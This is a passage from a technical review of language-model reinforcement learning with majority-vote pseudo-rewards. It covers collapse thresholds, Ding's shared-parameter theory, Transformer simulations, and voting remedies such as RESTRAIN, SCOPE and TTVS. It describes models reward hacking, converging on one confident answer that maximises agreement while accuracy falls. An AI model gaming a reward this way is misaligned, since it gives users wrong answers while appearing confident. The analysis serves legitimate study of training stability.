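In single-pass runs on four collections of problems, He and colleagues saw clear reward hacking on the two largest, which had about 40,000 and 56,000 problems. Accuracy was steady or still rising on the two smaller ones, which had about 8,000 and 17,000. But a single pass through a larger collection is also a longer run, so we can't tell from these results how much of the difference is due to the number of problems and how much to the length of training.

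To separate them, He and colleagues trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each, with 32 problems per step.

| Problems in the subset | Average uses of each problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

Runs on the three smallest problem sets were repeated with three random seeds. The runs on 32 problems never collapsed, and those on 512 always did. With 32 problems, the rollouts soon agreed almost completely, while their true accuracy on those problems stayed high.

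Every run had the same number of steps, so the difference in outcome came from the size of the training set. For this model and dataset, the threshold for collapse lies somewhere between 128 and 512 problems, but it isn't a general limit. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 919 older AIME problems for ten passes, or about 570 steps, and it did at least as well as when it was trained with correct answers. Zuo and colleagues' models also improved over ten passes through the 500 problems of MATH-500.

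He and colleagues propose that training on a small set of problems changes the policy only locally, so the model learns to answer those problems consistently while its general behaviour stays much the same. In support, they report a KL divergence of 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice as much on 512. These figures are presumably averages per token, because raising one answer's share from 60% to 100% requires a divergence of at least 0.51 over the whole response. The policy drifted further on the larger set, as the proposal predicts, but the difference is modest given that one run stayed stable and the other collapsed. It also doesn't show whether the larger drift caused the collapse or resulted from it.

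Shafayat and colleagues offer a related explanation, based on a run on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. By the end, the model's rollouts agreed on a single answer for nearly every problem, yet accuracy stayed high. They suggest that rollouts on a small set quickly become unanimous, which stops the updates. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts still disagree, and giving the same answer to all of them may be easier than learning to solve them. But collapse doesn't require a constant supply of new problems, because the 512-problem runs used each problem about 38 times and still collapsed.

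Test-time training usually involves few problems, so it may often avoid collapse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, using all 40 at every step. The consensus reward and true accuracy both rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. When they trained on the full DAPO set with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell, as before.

Wrong labels on a small set don't necessarily cause collapse either. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, its accuracy on other benchmarks still improved. The wrong answers were mostly confined to the training problems, whereas collapse destroys accuracy on problems of every kind.

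### A push shared by all problems

These explanations don't predict how many problems are too many. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Peize Ding, 2026) derives a threshold from the fact that all problems share the network's parameters.

The model starts with a single problem that has two possible answers, + and −. The policy answers + with probability $p$. The trainer samples three answers and rewards those in the majority, without subtracting the group's mean. The average update to the log-odds of + is then

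$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The factor $2p-1$ is the difference between a + answer's chance of being in the majority and a − answer's chance. A + answer is in the majority unless both other samples are −, so its chance is $1-(1-p)^2$. For a − answer, the chance is $1-p^2$. The drift $F$ is therefore positive when + is the more likely answer and negative when − is, so training makes the more likely answer even more likely. The drift fades as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. For groups of three, GRPO multiplies $F$ by $\sqrt{2}$ but doesn't change its shape.

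Now consider two problems for which the policy's more likely answers differ. Let $z$ be the log-odds (logit) of +, with $z=0.5$ for the first problem and $z=-0.5$ for the second, so the policy gives the more likely answer to each problem 62% of the time. Suppose some parameter moves both logits in the same direction. Training on the first problem pushes this parameter towards + with a strength of 0.058, and training on the second pushes it towards − just as strongly, so the two pushes cancel.

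Suppose sampling noise then raises both logits by 0.1. The model is now more confident on the first problem, which pushes towards + with 0.067, and less confident on the second, which pushes towards − with only 0.047. The net push is towards +, so the next updates tend to raise both logits further, and the small imbalance grows.

Problems on which the policy is confident have the opposite effect. If the logits start at 2 and −2, the same shift leaves a push of 0.076 towards + and 0.084 towards −, so the updates tend to undo the shift. The effect reverses where $F$ is largest, which is when the policy gives its preferred answer 79% of the time.

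### The critical number of problems

For a training set of $N$ problems, Ding writes the logit of problem $i$ as $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$. The parameter $u_i$ affects only that problem, while $v$ affects all of them, and the coupling $\lambda$ measures how strongly. In a language model, $v$ could stand for anything that moves all answers in the same direction, such as a preferred number or a bias towards short answers. On average, each logit changes at the rate

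$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}\,F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average drift over all problems. The first term makes each problem more confident in its own answer. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem comes up less often. The second term is the shared push, which collects the updates from every problem and so doesn't weaken as the set grows.

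The outcome depends on which process is faster. In a small set, the problems become confident before the shared push has grown much, and from then on they resist it. In a large set, they stay undecided for longer, which gives a chance imbalance time to grow until it changes the answers of the problems on the other side. This happens above a critical number of problems:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

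Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, and $a$ is the starting logit of each problem's preferred answer. $F(a)$ is the drift at $a$, and $F^*$ is the largest possible drift, about 0.096. The numerator is the amplification needed for collapse, on a logarithmic scale. Ding estimated it from simulations at about 2.6.

With $a = 0.5$, $F(a)$ is 0.058 and the logarithm in the denominator is 0.514. A coupling of 0.1 then gives

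$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{0.1^2 \times 0.514} \approx 506$$

Doubling the coupling to 0.2 divides this by four, to about 126. At a coupling of 0.1, the formula implies that a small imbalance, as long as it remains small, grows by a factor of 1.9 with 128 problems, 14 with 512 and about 37,000 with 2,048, so the transition is fairly abrupt.

The threshold of 506 matches the boundary that He and colleagues found, but only because of the value chosen for the coupling $\lambda$. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ in a large language model, and other values would move the threshold, so the match is an illustration rather than a confirmed prediction.

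Initial confidence also has a large effect on the threshold. If the policy starts by giving its preferred answers 75% of the time instead of 62%, the threshold at a coupling of 0.1 rises to about 10,000. This may help explain why Shafayat and colleagues could train on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, for three passes without collapse.

### What the simulations show

Ding tested the formula by simulating the model with sampled answers, majority votes and random batches. At the start, the preferred answers were evenly divided between + and −, and 80% of them were correct. With a coupling of 0.1 and a starting logit of 0.5, the simulated threshold was 536 problems, close to the formula's 506. With far fewer problems, accuracy stayed near 80% while the consensus reward rose. With far more, the reward reached 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%, because all the problems ended with the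 same answer. Near the threshold, some runs collapsed and others with identical settings did not.

Raising the coupling from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the threshold from 5,750 problems to 60, roughly as the formula predicts. Batch size mattered much less, since a 16-fold increase only about doubled the threshold. When every problem started with at least 80% confidence, no problem's answer changed, even in runs ten times as long.

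The optimizer made a larger difference. The formula assumes plain gradient steps, but language-model training usually uses a variant of Adam, which rescales the update to each parameter. With Adam and a coupling of 0.2, the threshold was about 900 problems instead of about 100.

Larger groups also raised the threshold under GRPO, from 548 problems with three samples to 1,557 with 16. He and colleagues found that more rollouts bring collapse sooner, but both results can hold if the full DAPO set is far above the threshold for any group size. A vote over more samples picks the leading answer more reliably. This strengthens the drift on undecided problems, so a run that is going to collapse may do so faster.

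Shared parameters can also protect a run. If training on one problem makes the policy more confident in its current answers to other problems, all the problems leave the undecided range sooner. When Ding added this protective coupling to the simulation, the threshold rose. At a protective strength of 0.05, no run with up to 32,768 problems collapsed. Wilson and colleagues' gradient measurements show that language models share a great deal between problems. But Wilson and colleagues measured movement towards correct answers, whereas this protection strengthens current answers whether they are right or wrong.

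### Tests on a small Transformer

In the simulations, Ding chose the couplings. A real network has many parameters that affect several problems at once, so Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. Given six digits, the network had to decide whether the first three add up to more than the last three. Brief training with correct answers brought it to 82% or 89% accuracy, depending on how long that training lasted. Ding then trained it on majority votes over three samples.

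Many of these runs collapsed in the same way as the language models. The reward approached 1, accuracy fell to 50%, and the network gave the same answer to every input. For one starting network, none of the six runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all six did with 512 or more. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the same network's answers less consistent, increased the number of collapses from 29 to 37 out of 42.

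To test whether collapse needs a shared direction, Ding built a second version of the network. It computes the output for the original input and subtracts the output for the same input with its two halves swapped, so a parameter change that shifts all outputs equally has no effect. None of the 168 runs with this version collapsed. The design partly guarantees this result, because the network must give opposite answers to an input and its swapped version and so can't give the same answer to everything.

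Adding a shared bias back at varying strengths was more informative. At the two highest strengths, where an update on one problem initially moved the answers to other problems about half and three quarters as much as it moved its own, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, at least in a small network with two possible answers.

Preventing the network from giving every problem the same answer did not preserve accuracy. Ding took a network that collapsed in seven of eight runs and added a bonus for using both answers equally often across each batch. With a weight of 0.5 or more, none of 24 runs ended with one answer for everything, but accuracy still fell to about chance, a failure that checking only for a repeated answer would miss. The network had become confident in answers that were evenly split but had little to do with the task. Ding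 attributes this to other shared directions, which shift many answers at once but leave the two answers balanced.

The theory was much worse at predicting which runs would collapse. Ding measured each network's couplings and confidence before training on votes and put them into the simulation. The simulation correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse for 71% of the 154 combinations of network, settings and training-set size. Always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%.

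The simulation was better at ranking the risk. Given one run that collapsed and one that didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the collapsed run about 87% of the time. But it underestimated the overall risk, predicting an average collapse probability of 46% when 71% of the runs collapsed. One network was so confident at the start that the predicted amplification was zero, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. High initial confidence therefore doesn't guarantee stability in a real network, although it did in the simulations.

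Part of the error arises because the couplings change during training. In one network, the protective coupling, measured relative to the effect of an update on its own problem, fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass. The couplings of the ordinary networks changed much less, so these changes do not explain why the confident ones collapsed. Ding suggested that other shared directions and chance imbalances in small training sets contributed, but did not separate their effects. Ding also did not test a pretrained language model, so it is unknown whether the same measurements would predict the threshold that He and colleagues observed.

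## Choosing the base model and the training problems

In Peize Ding's simulations, a policy that starts out confident can train on more problems before it collapses. Several experiments have varied the base model or the training problems, both of which a practitioner can choose before a real run.

### Model families and training stages

He and colleagues trained four models on the DAPO problems with the same majority-vote reward. Two were base models, which have had only pretraining. The other two had also been trained on worked examples, which for the DeepSeek model came from DeepSeek's larger R1 model.

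| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (base) | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | Failed by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Improved at first, collapsed later |

Because of lucky hits, a reward accuracy of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were right, and a reward accuracy near zero means that nearly every group agreed on a wrong answer.

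The two Qwen models differ in more than distillation. DeepSeek built its model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, rather than Qwen2.5-1.5B. In a wider comparison of 11 models, He and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was stable too. Its consensus reward and the distilled model's both stayed between 0.3 and 0.6, while the rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B and its instruction-tuned version reached 1.0 by step 180. Mathematical training therefore seems to matter more than fine-tuning itself. These runs made only one pass through the data, so the stable models might still have collapsed later.

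All the Llama models collapsed, first the base model, then the mathematical, fine-tuned and instruction-tuned versions. Llama models also gain less than Qwen models from short runs. In the TTRL experiments of Zuo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B improved by an average of 8.2 points across four benchmarks, compared with 14.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of Qwen's advantage may come from benchmark problems in its pretraining data.

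Measurements by Wilson and colleagues suggest another reason. They split a batch in two and compared the updates that correct answers would produce on each half. The cosine between the updates was 0.37 and 0.44 for two Llama models, and between 0.61 and 0.84 for three Qwen models. Llama's updates vary more from one set of problems to the next, so Llama probably needs more problems per step for the useful part of the update to outweigh the errors. Votes still gave the right direction on average for both Llama and Qwen, so a good direction at the start evidently doesn't guarantee a stable run.

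### Larger models gain more but may collapse sooner

Zuo et al. found that larger models gained more from TTRL, which they attribute to more accurate votes. The average improvement was 14.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.7 for Qwen2.5-32B. But He et al. found that larger models collapsed sooner on DAPO. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter OctoThinker model (a Llama variant trained on mathematics) outlasted the 8-billion version by about 40 steps.

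The two results are compatible because TTRL's runs used small test sets, while He and colleagues measured how long a run on a large one lasts before collapsing. They suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the reward. A larger model may also learn faster at the same learning rate and so reach every stage earlier, including collapse. A comparison of only two pairs of models is weak evidence for choosing a small one.

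Very small models have a different problem. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*. The table gives their accuracy on MATH-500 in percent.

| Model size | Before training | Majority vote | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.4 | 0.0 | 33.8 |
| 1.5B | 3.8 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| 3B | 54.2 | 63.8 | 64.4 |
| 7B | 58.2 | 73.6 | 73.8 |

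Early in training, the 0.5B model's rollout groups often contained no correct answer, so the votes produced wrong pseudo-labels. The model could still learn, since training on correct answers raised its score by 10 points. After training on votes, it scored 7.6% on GPQA, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped giving readable answers to most questions. Its GSM8K score is listed as 26.38 both before and after training, which is hard to believe given that its MATH-500 score fell to zero.

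The 1.5B model shows that a low starting score doesn't rule out a large gain. It began at 3.8% on MATH-500 but solved 55% of the GSM8K problems, so it could do some mathematics and was probably not giving its answers in the expected format. A trainer should therefore read some of a model's wrong responses before rejecting it for a low score.

### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. propose comparing models by when they collapse. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. A model that collapses later should also gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers.

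They tested this on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. For each model, they measured how much one pass through DAPO with correct answers improved accuracy on AIME 2024. They report that the Model Collapse Step correlated strongly with this gain and predicted it at least as well as the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 before training. Guessing on multiple-choice questions can inflate pass@k but not the Model Collapse Step.

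To save time, they then made the runs collapse faster by updating on one problem at a time, with eight rollouts per problem. The seven runs collapsed after 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The order of the models stayed roughly the same as with gentler settings.

Three of these values are 22 or less, and the other four are 112 or more. A strong correlation could come mostly from the difference between these two groups, so it is weak evidence that a model that lasts 195 steps is a better choice than one that lasts 172. The gains are also uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

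Differences of a few steps may come from which problems are in each batch. If a collapsed policy gives the same answer to everything, and that answer is right for one problem in a batch of 64, reward accuracy is 1.6%, still above the threshold. If the answer is right for 2% of all problems, about 27% of batches contain no such problem, so the recorded step would come two or three steps late on average. That is enough to change the order of steps 14, 19 and 22.

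The estimated saving depends on the batch size. He and colleagues calculate that the seven short runs needed 1.19 billion tokens, whereas training all seven models with correct answers needed 6.66 billion, or 5.6 times as many. Both figures assume about 7,000 tokens per response, which is close to the maximum length. The figure for the short runs also assumes 32 problems per step, but the paper's default is 64. If the short runs used 64, the saving would be a factor of 2.8.

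Most of the saving also comes from weak models. At 32 problems per step, a model that collapses after 14 steps uses 448 problems, far fewer than the 17,000 in a full pass. One that lasts 195 steps uses 6,240, more than a third of the number used in the training that the test is meant to replace. A very stable model might not collapse at all, so the test needs a maximum number of steps set in advance.

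### The Model Collapse Step needs labels

Computing reward accuracy requires the correct answers, so the measurement needs ground-truth labels even though the training does not. He et al. say that the measure requires none, which contradicts their own definition of it.

Detecting collapse may not require many labelled problems. A trainer could sample responses to 100 of them at regular intervals and would easily see reward accuracy fall from 80% to almost nothing, although 100 problems are too few to locate the 1% threshold precisely. A sign of collapse that needs no labels, such as the same final answer appearing on unrelated problems, might work instead, but He et al. did not test whether such a sign would rank the models in the same order.

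### Gains by difficulty

The difficulty of the problems matters as well as the model. The table gives Zuo and colleagues' full results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. The last column shows each gain divided by the failure rate before training.

| Level | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 | 71.2 | +45.4 | 61% |
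| 2 | 33.0 | 76.2 | +43.2 | 64% |
| 3 | 36.3 | 76.3 | +40.0 | 63% |
| 4 | 32.5 | 58.7 | +26.2 | 39% |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 | 39.2 | +16.8 | 22% |

Training removed about the same share of failures on levels 1 to 3 and a much smaller share on levels 4 and 5. Accuracy before training would not have predicted this, because levels 1 and 5 started less than four points apart. Some failures on the easiest problems probably came from overlong responses, so a trainer who judges difficulty by pass rate should separately count responses that ran out of tokens.

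*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority also rises sharply with difficulty. Adding hard problems can ruin training for a weak model. Roy and colleagues' 0.5B model came close to collapse when they included problems from levels 3 and 4, and did far better on MATH-500 when they trained it only on levels 1 and 2.

Their remedy is to train on one difficulty level at a time, from easiest to hardest, with extra problems that a language model writes for each level. They also skip any problem on which no two rollouts agree, because the update would otherwise reinforce an arbitrary answer. Together, these changes brought the 0.5B model to 32.8% on MATH-500, one point below training with correct answers, but its GPQA score still fell from 28.8% to 22.7%. The 7B model gained almost nothing over plain majority voting (74.0%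 against 73.6%), so the curriculum mainly helps models that would otherwise fail.

### Training on the easiest third

Shafayat and colleagues suspected that training on hard problems leads to collapse sooner. To test this, they used Qwen2.5-Math-7B to sample 32 responses to each DAPO problem and kept the easiest third. They measured easiness in two ways, by the share of correct responses (the pass rate) and by the share of responses that gave the most common answer. The second measure needs no labels.

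With either subset, Self-Rewarded Training ran for three passes (about 1,090 steps) without collapse. By that point, accuracy in the run on all the problems had long been falling. Accuracy on held-out problems reached about the same level as it did when training on the full set with correct answers. The same subsets prevented collapse in Qwen3-14B-Base, even though they were selected using the smaller model. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might still cause collapse.

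The consensus reward on the easy problems rose quickly and settled at around 0.9, leaving little to learn from. At that level, the average size of the advantages under RLOO is at most 36% of what it is when half the rollouts agree. The easy subset may therefore delay collapse by weakening the updates. If so, the delay depends on the policy already being confident in its answers, whether or not they are right.

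The paper's link to the subset selected by vote share leads to the one selected by pass rate, so anyone who wants to repeat the vote-share selection should rebuild the subset.

### Confident mistakes pass the filter

The two selection rules give different results on problems where most of the policy's sampled solutions agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer is 24 and a filter keeps problems that score at least 50%.

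| Final answers in 32 responses | Pass rate | Vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 24 × 28, four others | 88% (keep) | 88% (keep) |
| 12 × 28, 24 × 2, two others | 6% (drop) | 88% (keep) |
| 24 × 10, 12 × 9, 13 others | 31% (drop) | 31% (drop) |

Filtering by vote share keeps the second problem because it appears easy, and training then reinforces the answer 12. It drops the third problem, even though the majority answer to that problem is correct.

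Comparing the votes for the two most common answers doesn't solve this. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes DiagEvo, a system that generates its own questions and filters them by difficulty and by the ratio of votes between the top two answers. Filtering by this ratio removes close contests such as the third problem, where chance could easily change the winner. But the second problem looks like one of the safest in the set, because 12 leads 24 by 28 votes to 2. Filtering code problems by the rank of the passing matrix has a similar limit.

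A clear majority can be wrong, and votes alone can't reveal the error, so Wang and colleagues use vote share only to judge how likely the winning answer is to change in a new set of samples.

How often a large majority is wrong depends on the subject and the model. In Ding's samples, almost half of GPT-4.1's large majorities on GPQA were wrong, so filtering by vote share would have kept many wrong labels.

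On DAPO, selecting by vote share delayed collapse as effectively as selecting by pass rate, so confident mistakes were either uncommon or did little harm there. Wilson and colleagues' results make it plausible that they did little harm, since errors on unrelated problems largely cancel within a batch. Wilson and colleagues therefore recommend fresh and varied problems. This advice seems to conflict with the finding that small training sets are safer, but it concerns the quality of each update more than the stability of a long run. Their training runs were short, and they did not analyse what happened after step 20.

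Filtering by agreement is most dangerous when many problems trigger the same misconception. A small labelled sample can show how common confident mistakes are. If 10 of 50 randomly chosen problems that passed the filter have a wrong majority answer, the error rate among all problems that passed is about 20%, give or take 11 points. Reading those 10 would also show whether the mistakes have a common cause.

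## Changing the vote to delay or prevent collapse

Unlike filtering the problems, some remedies change how the trainer turns sampled answers into rewards. Two groups of 16 responses to the divisor problem help compare these remedies.

| Group | 12 (wrong) | 24 (correct) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 6 | 5 | 5, all different |
| Confident | 14 | 2 | 0 |

A better voting rule could plausibly recover the correct answer in the contested group, where one vote decides the outcome. This is harder in the confident group, because the policy consistently gives the wrong answer. With a plain majority vote, GRPO assigns each correct response an advantage of −0.77 in the contested group and −2.65 in the confident one.

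### Taking the vote once

Shafayat and colleagues tried taking every vote before training. They sampled answers to the training problems from the starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and used the majority answers as labels for the whole run. The rollouts still came from the current policy. Training was much more stable than with fresh votes, and accuracy was similar.

Frozen labels remove the reward for collapsing, because a policy that answers "1" to everything is rewarded only where the starting model's majority answer was 1. A run by He et al. with fixed rewards did collapse, but it also kept reusing the original responses, whereas Shafayat et al. did not reuse them.

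The drawback is that wrong labels are never corrected, so label accuracy can't rise above the starting model's. In both groups above, 12 would remain the target for the whole run, even if training on other problems later made 24 the most common answer.

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, tested frozen labels on about 14,000 DAPO problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base scored less than a point higher with frozen labels than with TTRL, and an 8-billion-parameter OctoThinker model scored about two points higher.

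### Giving every answer some weight

RESTRAIN, Yu and colleagues' own method, targets majorities that win narrowly and are wrong. It treats each distinct answer $a_j$ in a group as a possible label, computes the GRPO loss for each one, and takes a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = u_x \sum_j w_j\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(x, a_j), \qquad w_j = \frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_\ell g(f_\ell)}$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of responses that give answer $a_j$, and $g$ is a Gaussian curve with width $\sigma = 0.5$ that gives frequent answers more weight. The factor $u_x$ is a weight for the whole problem.

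Yu and colleagues argue that a single correct response is enough for a valid positive signal, but that response also receives negative advantages from all the other labels. If the curve peaks at $f=1$, the combined advantages in the contested group are +0.06 for each response of 12, almost exactly 0 for each 24, and −0.07 for each of the other answers. The method therefore protects the correct answer mainly by making the update very small. In the confident group, each 12 gets +0.24 and each 24 gets −1.68. Both advantages are about a third smaller in magnitude than with a plain vote, but the update still strengthens the wrong answer.

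RESTRAIN has two further parts. The first gives every response an advantage of −1 if no answer has at least three of the 16 votes. Like ERPO's rank mask, this moves probability away from the sampled programs or answers without selecting a replacement. The second is a fixed problem weight $u_x$, computed by applying the same kind of curve to the starting model's largest vote share. It gives more weight to problems on which the starting model was confident, even when it was wrong. Neither part can lower the weight of 12 in the confident group.

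After training on DAPO, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% on the six benchmarks, compared with 38.0% before training, 42.2% when trained with TTRL and 51.4% when trained with correct answers. But changing any one of three settings removes most of the gain.

| Setting | Next lower value tried | Chosen value | Next higher value tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the curve, $\sigma$ | 0.25: 42.2% | 0.5: 51.0% | 1: 37.0% |
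| Size of the penalty | 0.1: 44.0% | 1: 51.0% | 2: 39.1% |
| Votes needed to avoid the penalty | 2: 42.5% | 3: 51.0% | 5: 43.0% |

Someone training a model without labels could not reliably find the right combination. The table of results also seems to contain an error, because on all six benchmarks the scores for a threshold of eight votes are identical to those for removing the frequency weights.

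About two fifths of RESTRAIN's gain over TTRL comes from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. RESTRAIN scored 80.9% there, compared with 73.7% for training on correct answers. Removing the problem weights lowered RESTRAIN's score on this benchmark by 17 points but hardly changed its four mathematics scores. Since the training problems were all mathematical, some of the gain on MMLU-STEM may come from answering in the expected format.

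Yu and colleagues also report that RESTRAIN outperforms TTRL when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trains on test problems (41.4% against 35.3%). The comparison mixes two ways of measuring accuracy, because RESTRAIN's scores come from greedy decoding, whereas TTRL's three scores match those of Zuo and colleagues, who averaged 16 sampled responses.

### Weighting votes by confidence

*Beyond Majority Voting* introduces SCOPE, which gives more weight to responses whose reasoning the model generated with more confidence. At each position, it averages the log-probabilities of the $k$ most probable tokens and reverses the sign. The result is high when nearly all the probability is on one token, because the alternatives then have very low probabilities. SCOPE averages this value within each reasoning step, and then over the steps, to get a confidence $C_i$ for response $i$. The label is the answer with the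 largest total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i C_i\, \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}_i = a]$$

In the contested group, 24 wins if the model's average confidence in responses ending in 24 is more than 20% higher than in those ending in 12. In the confident group, it would have to be seven times as high. So the rule can in principle overturn a consistent wrong answer, but probably only when the vote is close. Weighting votes by probability made almost no difference in Wang and colleagues' original work on self-consistency.

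SCOPE then forms subgroups by repeatedly drawing 32 responses at random, with replacement, from the 64 responses to a problem. A separate weighted vote sets each subgroup's label. SCOPE chooses the subgroup size by balancing agreement with the labels against the number of different labels. If the 64 responses had the same proportions as the contested group and equal confidence, about a third of the subgroups would be labeled 24. With the proportions of the confident group, practically none would.

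During training with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, label accuracy was 30.7%, compared with 25.4% for TTRL. It was 29.6% with a single subgroup, so most of the improvement did not require dividing the responses. A policy that has learned more also gives more accurate votes, so these figures don't measure the quality of the voting rule alone.

SCOPE's two changes, confidence weights and subgroups, also seem to work only together. When Qwen3-8B was trained on AIME 2024, TTRL reached 47.1%. SCOPE reached 47.7% without confidence weights, 47.9% without subgroups and 52.7% with both. The gain of about five points from combining them is equivalent to about one and a half of the 30 problems.

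### Asking the question in different words

If a mistake depends on the wording of a problem, rephrasing the problem may expose it. Co-rewarding-I rewards agreement between answers to a question and answers to a rephrased version. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with TTRL on DAPO, using questions rephrased by the larger Qwen3-32B. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 27.8% to 30.6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 46.4% to 46.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base, but did not improve for Qwen3-8B-Base. In the SCOPE experiments, which trained on test problems, Co-rewarding-I did worse than TTRL on both Qwen3 models tested.

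In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) have the policy write variants of its training questions. The policy first answers a question 32 times. If between 12.5% and 87.5% of the responses give the majority answer, the policy rewrites the question while seeing that answer. Training then uses both a separate vote for each wording and a single vote that pools responses from all the wordings.

The pooled vote is the part that could expose a mistake caused by wording, but on its own it improved accuracy very little. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, in percent:

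| Training | MATH-500 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL, 32 rollouts | 85.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |
| Pooled vote only | 86.4 | 62.6 | 43.9 |
| TTRL, 64 rollouts | 86.9 | 65.5 | 45.0 |
| Separate votes only | 88.4 | 69.8 | 46.6 |
| Both (TTVS) | 90.3 | 71.1 | 48.0 |

Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on more versions of the questions. Bai and colleagues point out that TTVS uses 32 rollouts per update, the same as TTRL. But the variants may add more updates to each pass through the data, so the total computation may still differ.

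Showing the policy the majority answer creates another risk. If that answer is 12, the policy could turn the divisor problem into one whose answer really is 12, such as counting the divisors of 360 that are multiples of 6. The pooled vote would then include extra votes for the original mistake. The prompt includes an instruction to preserve the problem's meaning, but the only automatic check on a variant is of its length.

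Neither method helps if the policy makes the same mistake for every wording of a question. GPT-4.1's confident errors on GPQA, for example, often persisted across prompts written by different people. TTVS also doesn't write variants for the most confident cases. The confident group, where exactly 87.5% of responses agree, would barely qualify, and it would be excluded if one more response were 12.

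### Voting again after unlearning

Dual Consensus takes a second vote from a temporarily altered copy of the policy. For each problem, the trainer:

1. samples 16 responses from the current policy;
2. copies the policy and takes one gradient step that lowers the probability of tokens the policy was confident about, using the loss $-\log(1-p)$;
3. samples 16 more responses from the altered copy;
4. picks the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its shares in the two sets, $p_0$ and $p_1$:

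$$a^* = \arg\max_a \frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}$$

Responses with this answer get a reward of 1. If the first vote chose a different answer, responses with that answer get 0.5. All others get 0. The trainer discards the altered copy and updates the original policy. It includes the second set of responses in this update only when recent votes have been fairly consistent.

Suppose 12 falls from 40% of responses in the first set to 15% in the altered copy, while 24 falls only from 30% to 25%. The harmonic means are 0.22 for 12 and 0.27 for 24, so 24 wins. If the other 30% of responses in the first set are scattered, the average reward in an update on that set is 0.5. Responses ending in 12 also receive 0.5, so their advantage is zero, and the update favours 24 without directly penalizing 12.

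For the confident group, 24 could win only if the share of 12 fell from 87.5% to less than about 15%. The harmonic mean is always less than twice the smaller share, so 24, which starts at 12.5%, must score below 0.25 even if the altered copy gives it every time. A larger unlearning step might lower the share of 12 enough, but it can also damage the model. When Du and colleagues raised the step size from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 56.3% to 50.5%.

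Du and colleagues' proof that the method finds the correct answer assumes that unlearning suppresses the wrong answer much more than the right one. But the loss doesn't depend on correctness, so if the correct answer is dominant, unlearning targets it instead. They acknowledge that when both votes share a mistake, training can reinforce it.

The second vote contributed little to the measured gain. On Qwen3-8B-Base, replacing it with the ordinary majority answer from the first set lowered the average from 56.3% to 56.0%.

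### Rewarding variety as well as agreement

EVOL-RL, developed by Zhou and colleagues, keeps the majority vote and adds a reward for responses whose reasoning differs in meaning from the others. The added reward is meant to counter the loss of variety that majority voting alone causes.

Novelty isn't evidence of correctness, though, and an unusual derivation of 12 can earn the bonus too. If agreement counts for more than novelty, responses ending in 12 still score higher than those ending in 24. Like TTRL-Guard's reward for losing answers, the bonus can at best keep the model producing 24 occasionally until updates on other problems make that answer more common.

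In the SCOPE experiments on Qwen3-8B, EVOL-RL scored lower than TTRL on AIME 2024 (41.2% against 47.1%) but higher on AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, and both averaged about 58.2%. These experiments generally limited responses to 3,072 tokens, a quarter of the limit in Zhou and colleagues' runs. The shorter limit may have put longer, less common reasoning at a disadvantage.

The marginal-entropy bonus from Peize Ding's theory of collapse rewards variety between problems instead. In the version with two possible answers, the trainer adds

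$$\beta H(\bar p), \qquad H(\bar p) = -\bar p \ln \bar p - (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)$$

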